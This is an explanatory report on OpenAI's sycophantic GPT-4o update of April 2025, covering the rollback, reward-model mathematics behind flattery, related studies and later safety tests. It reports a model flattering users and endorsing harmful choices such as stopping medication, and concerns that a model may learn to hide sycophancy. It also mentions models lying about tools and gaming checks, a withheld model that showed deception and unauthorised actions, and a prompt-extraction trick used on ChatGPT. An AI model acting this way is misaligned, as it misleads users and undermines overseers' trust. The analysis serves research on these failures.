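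Some users who noticed the sycophancy wrote custom prompts or instructions to make ChatGPT more critical, a topic that made up about 8% of the discussion. Others learned to skip the compliments, moved to other chatbots, or stopped using AI for personal matters. According to Know Your Meme, a Reddit user had already shared instructions in April for making GPT-4o "go cold". These may not have worked for everyone, since the X user with the sceptical sister also complained that the updated model was ignoring custom instructions.

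Noshin and colleagues also found people who welcomed the behaviour. They estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and about 10% positive ones. Some who valued it were dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or lacked supportive friends and family. Several said ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis, and some credited it with saving their lives. The researchers concluded that trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, though they also found users who had become dependent on the praise.

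The two percentages are rough because the researchers produced them by matching words against a list of terms associated with emotions, which can misread sarcasm. The half-point gap between them is too small to mean much. A search for words about flattery would also rarely find people who never noticed any. Still, the study helps explain why users in the A/B test preferred HH while so many people on social media hated it, since some users may have liked what others complained about. Nolan quotes another explanation from Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, who compared HH to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then met with public anger. She guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but become too much when they are everywhere. Both explanations could be true, and OpenAI has not published data that would distinguish between them.

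### The change to the system prompt

OpenAI's first remedy was to rewrite the system prompt late on Sunday. The company did not publish the text, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing it before and after the change. Willison (2025) compared the two versions. The old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, and continued: "Try to match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI replaced this passage with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and also asked for professionalism and "grounded honesty".

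OpenAI confirmed that the old prompt's line about matching the user's vibe did not cause the flattery, and other observers said the line had been there long before the update. Willison had at first blamed the line, and later added a correction. It was an easy inference from comparing the two prompts, and Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had encouraged it. He wrote on Monday that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found "an antidote". The new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Noshin and colleagues quote a Reddit user who, months later, was still citing the old line as proof that OpenAI had built in sycophancy on purpose.

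Engineers can change a system prompt quickly because it is text, and all new conversations will then use the edited version. Post-training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text, including the system prompt. An instruction not to flatter makes flattering replies less likely, but it does not remove the tendency that training put into the weights. Its effect also depends on what the model treats as flattery, which the same training may have distorted.

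According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin similarly argued during the rollback that once developers have fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, they cannot switch the behaviour off with a prompt. Steven Adler warned in a message to Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it’ll be obvious". Users would find that harder to catch than open flattery, since they caught HH largely through its absurd excesses. Adler had no evidence that the new prompt had this effect. Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford University, told Goldman that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models.

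OpenAI said only that the new prompt was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", and McLaughlin said on Monday that the model should already be "slightly better". The company has not published measurements of HH's answers under the two prompts. VentureBeat dates the AISafetyMemes post about medication to Monday, after the change, but the conversation may have taken place earlier. The new prompt was still a sensible first step, since it took little effort and reached users at least a day before the rollback was complete.

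### Why the rollback took a day

A rollback replaces the weights as well as the instructions, so it removes whatever the latest round of training added. OpenAI started the rollback on Monday and said it took around 24 hours "to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues across the deployment". It did not describe the procedure. In general, a company that runs a model on many machines has to load the old weights in stages while the other machines keep serving users, and engineers check each stage for errors before starting the next. A failure while switching every machine at once could take down the whole service.

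Free users got the earlier version back first. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a Tuesday post in which Altman wrote that the rollback had begun the previous night and was "100%" complete for free users. He hoped that paid users would follow later that day, and did not explain the order. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that the older version was running for all users by late Tuesday. Some paying customers therefore had HH for several hours longer than free users, though with the revised prompt.

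### The choice of GG

OpenAI told users on 29 April that they now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", without saying which one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the Times that it was GG, the version from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the version from 20 November 2024. The Times's account is more likely to be right, because its reporters had interviewed OpenAI employees. OpenAI also wrote on 2 May that it had returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and the previous general update in its release notes is from 27 March.

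The Times reported that GG was better at mathematics, science and coding, and that OpenAI did not want to lose those improvements by going back further. In March the company had told users that the new version wrote cleaner code for websites, was better at finding necessary changes in existing code, and more reliably produced programs that ran. GG had also been in general use for four weeks, so OpenAI knew how it behaved at full scale. It could not have known that about a hastily retrained model.

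But GG was also too flattering. Responding to the complaints on Sunday, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which were GG and HH, had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He had thus criticised the version OpenAI was about to restore, and the company's description of it as more balanced was true mainly in comparison with HH. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, a post from the days of the update, Goedecke wrote that people had been mocking OpenAI's models for their flattery for months and that HH had made it worse.

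Going back to the January version would have undone the March improvements, and it might not have solved the problem, because some of the strange emails Altman received in March may have been about that version. OpenAI could also have restored GG for a few days and then replaced it with a less flattering version. Altman did promise further fixes to the model's personality, but GG, which the Times counts among the sycophantic versions, became the default again.

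Early impressions of the restored version were mixed. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It first offered to explore the idea as a metaphor, then said there was no evidence that any human was a literal deity. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began its answer with "Nah". ChatGPT's reply was much more sober than HH's reply to the self-described god and prophet, but the reporter had asked a question, whereas the earlier user had made a claim and might have wanted support. The new system prompt may also have helped, since Goldman describes it as the one in use after the rollback. Two weeks later, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found "little evidence that anything was actually fixed".

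On the Monday when the rollback began, the ChatGPT teams had gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Turley remembered thinking they needed to solve the problem "frickin’ quickly". As GG was being restored to users, the teams started examining the ingredients of HH to find out which had produced the flattery.

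## Why the training produced flattery

OpenAI first explained HH's flattery on 29 April, saying that it had relied too much on short-term feedback when adjusting the model's default personality, and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May, it said that several changes to the training had together weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

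### The two explanations compared

The accounts are compatible if the short-term feedback in the first post is the thumbs data in the second. But that feedback is the cause in the first post and only one of several causes in the second, where the loss of a counterweight matters at least as much. The difference affects how OpenAI could fix the problem. If it had simply measured satisfaction too early, it could keep training for satisfaction and measure it later. That might not be enough if the counterweight had become too weak.

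The posts also leave unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since the company had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, read the post the same way and thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. Yet on 29 April OpenAI had described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of its normal method. Perhaps engineers had previously used the clicks indirectly, for instance to choose training examples, and began to score answers with them in April, but OpenAI has not clarified this.

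OpenAI called its second account an "early assessment" and said it was still working to understand fully what had gone wrong. It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It did not say what the primary signal measures, how far its influence fell, or whether staff knew before the release that this signal was restraining sycophancy. If they had known, weakening it without testing for sycophancy was a much worse mistake than if they only worked it out afterwards.

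Engineers could check this account directly by retraining HH several times, leaving out one change each time, and comparing how much the resulting models flatter. OpenAI reports no such test in either post. It tested the changes separately before the release, but without a measure of sycophancy, those tests could not confirm or refute the account. Testing every combination of the three changes OpenAI named (user feedback, memory and fresher data) would require eight models, but leaving out one at a time would require only three new models besides HH.

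### From rewards to behaviour

Without OpenAI's data, outsiders can still check whether its account makes sense mathematically. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards answers with a high total reward R, the weighted sum of the separate signals, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

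P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(β × R(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. P₀ is the probability that the starting model gives y, and P is the probability after training. β measures how strongly the training pushes the model towards high-reward answers, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this result.

If there are just two possible answers, one flattering and one candid, Z cancels out and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

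odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp(β × (R of flattering answer − R of candid answer))

Training therefore increases flattery when the flattering answer has the higher reward, and reduces it when the candid one does. With many possible answers the condition is a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to rise together:

change in the share of flattery = Cov(g, exp(β × R)) / Z

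The quantity g is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other, and the covariance is taken over the answers the starting model would give. If flattering answers have a higher average value of exp(β × R) than other answers, the covariance is positive and flattery grows. When β is small, so that training changes the model only slightly, flattery grows if flattering answers have a higher average reward than the others.

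A hypothetical example shows how changes can combine. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the candid answer or the flattering one, and the candid answer earns 0.6 more total reward. Two training changes each cut that difference by 0.35. The table gives the share of flattering answers after training with β = 5 and with β = 20.

| Changes made | Lead of the candid answer | Flattering share, β = 5 | Flattering share, β = 20 |
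|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 4.7% | Under 0.001% |
| One | 0.25 | 22.3% | 0.7% |
| Both | −0.10 | 62.2% | 88.1% |

With β = 5, the first change adds about 18 percentage points of flattery, and the second, though equally large, adds 40. Measuring flattery after the first change would still have given a clear warning, since the share more than quadruples. With β = 20, flattery stays almost at zero until both changes are in place, and then nearly nine in ten answers flatter. Smaller changes are also harder to notice. If seven changes each cut the lead by 0.1, the first would raise flattery only from 4.7% to 7.6% at β = 5, but all seven together would raise it to 62.2%, the same as the two larger changes.

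So OpenAI's claim that individually harmless changes combined to cause sycophancy is mathematically plausible, and under strong training, even testing each change for sycophancy might have missed the problem. But the numbers are invented, so they don't show that this is what happened.

The three changes that OpenAI named probably affect different parts of the formula. User feedback changes R, and it can reduce the primary signal's influence even if nobody lowers that signal's weight. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores the candid answer 0.6 higher, a thumbs signal with a weight of 0.5 that scores the flattering answer 0.7 higher cuts the candid answer's lead by 0.35. Fresher data changes P₀ if OpenAI used it before reinforcement learning. At β = 5, a starting model that flatters 85% of the time instead of 50% has the same effect as cutting the lead by another 0.35. Memory adds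 text to the prompt x, which can change both the probabilities and the rewards.

### An experiment with one added signal

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the kind of comparison that OpenAI's posts lack, though for a different product. Researchers at Meta trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to earn more "Love Reactions", the heart emojis that Meta AI chatbot users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers received one. The researchers first trained a separate model on a million examples to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart, then used that prediction as a reward signal.

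The researchers compared three versions trained identically except for the weight on this signal, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the 0.3 version received 28% more. But helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. The most visible change the researchers saw in the answers was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. They also warned that pushing too hard for hearts could lead a model to sign off repeatedly with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

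This supports a central step in OpenAI's second account, because a new signal made the older ones less effective even though their weights had not changed. The heart predictor also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

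The experiment has clear limits as evidence about HH. Users give hearts much less often than thumbs-ups, and a heart expresses more warmth. The offline scores came from reward models rather than from people who had checked the advice. The researchers did not measure sycophancy, so the model might have given candid criticism in a bubbly tone.

Their data on returning users bear on OpenAI's first explanation. When the share of answers that got hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up clicks, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, but they suggest that users who immediately like the answers they get also tend to return. A company that replaced clicks with a longer-term measure such as retention might therefore reward much the same behaviour.

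People disagree about whether developers should train on such signals at all. Emmett Shear, whom *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes at length, argues that they should not. He said that a model that learns to cheat on a reward for solving mathematics problems gives a bad answer, but one that learns to cheat on a reward from users will try to "hack our minds". OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Han and colleagues judged that their middle version struck a healthy balance. Their result shows that giving the signal a small weight can raise approval with only a modest loss in the scores they tracked, but they did not track the harm that worries Shear.

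### How human preferences can reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues ask where a reward for agreement would come from. They define sycophancy more narrowly than OpenAI does, as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Their analysis starts from a preference model (also called a reward model), which usually turns people's choices into scores through the rule

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

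where σ again produces a probability. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can reveal a preference for agreement. For each such pair, the researchers convert the agreeing answer's chance of winning into log-odds, which are positive above 50% and negative below it, and take the average. If the rule fits people's choices exactly, a positive average means that the learned reward favours agreement on average, and gentle training will then make the model more sycophantic. If the rule fits only roughly, the average has to exceed an error margin before the conclusion follows.

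The reward can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few cases that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh a mild, common preference for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it endorses something awful. It wins about 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward favours correction. The reverse is also possible, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell from HH's popularity alone how its reward signals treated flattery.

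Strong training favours the highest-scoring individual answers, even if their group scores lower on average. For example, a model might start out flattering half the time, with every flattering answer scoring 1, while nine in ten candid answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Training with β = 0.5 raises flattery to 55%, but training with β = 2 cuts it to 15%, because the few high-scoring candid answers become much more common. A few very high-scoring flattering answers could have the opposite effect. The formula also implies that the shift is small wherever the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. This may help explain why HH's scores on subjects such as mathematics did not reveal the problem, as a model has less room to shift on a calculation it is sure of than on advice about a break-up.

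Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people favour responses that match their own beliefs. This would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs data, but the researchers did not test the conjecture.

They did test whether existing reward models favour agreement. They reused Sharma and colleagues' factual questions, in which the user suggests or disputes an answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

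They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

These results fit both halves of OpenAI's second account. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, as a signal that holds sycophancy in check should, but it favoured agreement on a large minority, and optimisation then amplified that agreement. However, the researchers generated one set of answers with instructions to support the user and the other with instructions to put accuracy first, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. Some prompts also contain no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's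 favourite colour and suggests blue. The study used no thumbs data and did not test praise or emotional validation, the most common complaints about HH.

The proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected R = R − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right λ keeps the trained model from becoming more sycophantic than the starting model, while changing the rest of its training as little as possible. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty when choosing among several answers.

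In the worked example, the correction is weaker than it sounds. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, so the penalty λ is 0.1 and the share of flattery falls from 62% to 50%, the starting model's level. OpenAI would need a penalty of 0.7 to get back to the earlier release's 5%. With only one change, λ is zero because training still reduces flattery compared with the starting model, even though the new release flatters more than four times as often as the old one. To keep flattery from rising between releases, a company would have to set the limit at the previous release's level.

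It would also need a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Models often agree by leaving something out or framing it kindly, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. To help with a case like HH, the detector would also have to catch unearned praise.

### How strong the preference for agreement is

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people's preference for agreement is weaker and more uneven than the strong, general preference that would make any signal from users dangerous. The Meta researchers used an automated grader to judge how far an answer supports the user and whether the user's claim deserves support. They applied it to three sets of human choices between answers. For each set, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more supportive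 answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less supportive one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website for comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers, asked to choose as if they had written the requests | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

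Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and people often preferred support when it was appropriate, such as when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their evidence does count against attributing the HH result to a universal preference for flattery.

The findings are less reassuring about ChatGPT's thumbs data. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most similar to that data, because ordinary users vote on answers in real use. The preference for support in Chatbot Arena was especially large when the user held an invalid view about morals or other people, and it rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9 as the stakes rose. The Chatbot Arena pattern is what Shapira and colleagues' conjecture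 would predict, but it doesn't test the conjecture because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

Training can also turn a weak preference in the data into a strong tendency in the model. In the worked example, a flattering answer that leads by only 0.1 is given 88% of the time when β is 20. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the human choices but did not train a model on them, so they cannot say how much flattery would have resulted.

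The researchers trained language models using scores from another language model, which judged their answers against written criteria. They picked 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. They then had a Claude model write the criteria without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria still rewarded it, including those for "social harmony", which favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

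For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model to express the value and another to express its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. This difference of almost 3 points had grown throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps. In all 20 pairs, the copy trained to express the value agreed inappropriately more often, but the researchers had chosen the values to produce this effect. With 20 values picked at random, that copy did so more often in some pairs and less often in others.

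Flattery may also have entered the training through criteria meant to make the model kind. OpenAI said in its first post that it had designed ChatGPT's personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and acknowledged that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects. OpenAI has not disclosed whether automated judges scored any of HH's answers. If they did, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may not have been the only signal that favoured agreement.

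### The role of memory

OpenAI was more cautious about blaming memory than user feedback. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases", but had no evidence of a broad increase. Willison, who was already suspicious of the feature, concluded that it might be involved but was not definitively the cause. Mowshowitz predicted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that memory would make flattery more effective, if only because the model could tailor its answers to what a particular user finds flattering.

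Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar idea in 14 models, including a version of GPT-4o. Each model answered 3,298 messages from invented users with known beliefs and interests, and the messages were designed to draw out agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

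Long conversations had smaller effects. Without a profile, about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation had been with a different person. The same amount of unrelated science, mathematics and coding lowered it by about 1.5 points, so the rise depended on the subject of the added text, not just its length.

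On average, then, personal information made these models more agreeable, a stronger finding than OpenAI reported about memory. The study probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote messages to suit each invented user and placed a tidy profile next to them, while real memories are patchier and often irrelevant to the question. The study also compares having a profile with having none, whereas HH changed how an existing memory feature worked. The relevant comparison would be between the old and new versions of that feature, with the same users and questions, and OpenAI has not published one.

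Other research suggests that some agreement has little to do with pleasing the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also change their answers to match positions attributed to other sources, especially sources presented as more reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models followed the outside source more often. Models may therefore agree with a user's false claim because they give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt. If so, memory could increase agreement simply by adding more of the user's views to the prompt. But this account deals with factual claims, and it doesn't easily explain why a model would describe a plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius.

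### How OpenAI traced a different fault

A year after the rollback, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced an odd behaviour to a particular reward: several later models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that 66.7% of the mentions came from conversations in which the user had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of all responses.

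Engineers then compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. They also found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without an instruction to be nerdy as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it, and that reusing model-written answers as training examples could reinforce it.

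The same kind of spread may have occurred with HH. Meta's users gave hearts mostly in conversations about personal subjects, recommendations and bonding with the AI. If ChatGPT users also gave thumbs-up for warmth largely in personal conversations, training on those clicks could still have made the model praise spreadsheets and business plans effusively. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the clicks by type of conversation.

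The goblin audit is weaker than the test described above because it did not retrain a model with one ingredient missing, but it is also much cheaper. OpenAI could score answers from HH's training for flattery and check which reward signals gave the flattering ones higher scores. Flattery is harder to recognise than the word "goblin", and graders would disagree about some answers, but even a rough comparison could show whether the thumbs signal rewarded flattery and whether the primary signal penalised it. Neither of OpenAI's posts about HH includes such a comparison.

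## What OpenAI promised to change and what it did

On 2 May 2025, three days after restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, OpenAI listed six changes to how it would test and announce updates. In the most important, it promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before every launch and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to stop a launch. It would do so on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' impression that the April update felt off could have stopped its release.

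The other five commitments were looser. OpenAI planned to let volunteers try models and comment on them before release in an opt-in "alpha" phase, but only "in some cases". It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, without saying by how much or by when. It would also work on better evaluations of whether models follow the Model Spec, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. On 29 April, it had already promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily and to let people choose from several default personalities.

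The table compares these promises with what OpenAI had made public by the end of September 2026. "Not verifiable" means OpenAI may have kept the promise, but outsiders cannot tell.

| Promise | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block launches over behaviour | Partly kept | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and unauthorised actions; there is no publicly known case involving flattery or tone |
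| Opt-in alpha phase | Not verifiable | The release notes do not mention one |
| More weight for hands-on testing | Not verifiable | OpenAI does not publish its launch reviews |
| Better offline and A/B tests | Partly kept | Several new offline tests; no account of changes to A/B tests |
| Evaluate adherence to the Model Spec | Partly kept | New tests cover emotional reliance and mental health, but not the whole document |
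| Announce small updates with known limitations | Partly kept | Many announcements, few limitations |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Partly kept | Scores for GPT-5 in 2025, but none among the main safety results for the newest models |
| Weight long-term satisfaction | Not verifiable | OpenAI has not published its measures or weights |
| Choice of personalities | Kept | Users can set ChatGPT's style, warmth and use of emojis |

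### Notice of small updates

After May 2025, OpenAI regularly announced subtle changes of the kind it had expected HH to be. In January 2026, its release notes described a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant, a successor to GPT-4o, more conversational. In February they described a more measured tone, and in May a more natural style with fewer bullet points. Users who noticed a change in ChatGPT's manner could now often find out when it was made and roughly what it involved.

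OpenAI was much less consistent about reporting limitations. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice feature could lower audio quality and produce sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. Three days later, the entry for the model o3-pro listed features that did not work with it. No entry from then until August 2026 has a comparable section. The notes on tone describe only improvements, although the problem in April was a change of tone. For instance, OpenAI said the January prompt made the model better at adapting its tone to the context, but did not say whether it had checked that the model wasn't also adapting its opinions.

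OpenAI also added some changes to the notes late. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, spent on a problem at its standard and light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The change accidentally reduced thinking time at the extended setting too, which people choose when they want depth. OpenAI corrected this on 4 February, and the first entry in the notes about either the change or the error has that date, 25 days after the original change. The stakes were lower than in April 2025, but OpenAI had again followed user preference and caused a side effect that it fixed only after release.

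### The o4-mini rollback

On 6 June 2025, five weeks after making its commitments, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back another update. It had deployed this one, to the small reasoning model o4-mini, less than a week earlier. The update was supposed to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags", which normally mark material that may break the rules. The release notes contain no entry for the deployment, so users who relied on them learned of the update only when OpenAI announced the rollback.

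OpenAI did not say whether the model was producing more harmful material or the system was flagging harmless conversations. In *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot*, a thread on the company's community forum, one user wondered whether the update was why they kept getting flagged after asking the model to rewrite something it had generated. They eventually gave up on the conversation. That sounds like a false alarm, but the user was only guessing that the update caused it.

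The o4-mini rollback shows that OpenAI's monitoring could catch a bad update without a public outcry, at least when the fault raised a metric the company already tracked. Flattery would not necessarily raise such a metric, since praising a bad business plan breaks no content rule. The rollback also does not show OpenAI blocking a launch, because the update had passed whatever checks the company ran before release. The correction was not clearly faster than in April, when OpenAI began withdrawing HH four days after the first users received it.

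### New rules in the Model Spec

The February 2025 rule against sycophancy hardly covered the April update's most alarming replies, such as its praise for someone who had stopped taking medication. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. The new examples show the model acknowledging a person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas.

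The same revision added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Its examples include relationship advice and loneliness. The section would apply to the break-up advice that a Reddit user complained about in April.

Other revisions were less directly related to sycophancy. In September 2025 OpenAI added guidance on the default personality and made changes based on public input, which partly fulfilled its April promise to explore "democratic feedback". In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to agreement with a user's mistake, the first form of sycophancy that researchers measured.

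OpenAI has therefore filled the largest gap in its written rules. But HH broke a rule that had been in place for ten weeks, so testing models against the rules and acting on the results matters more than filling gaps in them.

### Tests for emotional reliance and delusion

On the day of the October revision, OpenAI published two relevant tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the document in which it reports the model's safety results. One test checks for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The other uses conversations in which a person shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. An automated grader judges whether each reply complies with OpenAI's policies.

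On the emotional-reliance test, the default model of 15 August complied in 50.7% of cases and the version of 3 October in 97.6%. On the mental-health test, compliance rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI had built both tests around situations that its existing models handled badly, so the August figures greatly overstate how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. The tests probably also exaggerate the improvement, since a new model will tend to do better on cases chosen for an older one's mistakes. This effect alone is unlikely to explain the rise of 65 percentage points on the mental-health test, but OpenAI did not say how closely the test conversations resembled the new model's training data.

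OpenAI released GPT-5, the next default model after GPT-4o, in August, three months after making its commitments. These tests did not exist yet, so OpenAI ran them on the model retrospectively. If they had been ready and OpenAI had treated the results as launch-blocking, a score of 27.3% would have been a strong reason to delay the release.

By March 2026 OpenAI was also testing whole conversations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who respond to what the model writes and try to draw out bad answers about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The grader checks every reply instead of only the last one. This improves on fixed prompts because a model can begin a conversation sensibly and gradually start to endorse a delusion. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than its predecessors on all of these tests.

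### Forecasts from real conversations

Difficult test cases cannot show how often a fault will occur once millions of people use a model, so for GPT-5.4 OpenAI tried to forecast fault rates before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. Researchers take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and automated graders check it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

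If X is the new model and Y the one already in use, the forecast for a behaviour c is

r_c(X → Y) = share of X's replies to Y's conversations that show c

and the researchers compare it with r_c(X), the share after release. They express the error as a ratio, the larger of the two numbers divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 when the true rate is 20 has the same error, 2, as a forecast of 40.

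The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers could compare the forecasts with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The rate of one of these kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models 13 times. The forecasts predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the older tests 7 times. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts across all 20 behaviours were on average no better than assuming no change. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

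| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe replies on mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts were very accurate for violent wrongdoing and lying about tools, but they predicted a small fall in each of the two behaviours closest to the harms of April 2025, and both rose. Failures involving emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common, although GPT-5.4 had outperformed its predecessors in the simulated conversations on the same subject.

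These results do not necessarily conflict. If more people turned to ChatGPT for companionship after the release, failures could have become more common overall even though the model handled such conversations better. The simulation may also have differed from real use, which Williams and colleagues consider the main cause of their largest errors. They revised the forecasts in April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, so these are not exactly the figures OpenAI had when it approved the launch. The actual rates do not account for OpenAI's other safeguards, and they cover only the Thinking models and users who let the company train on their data.

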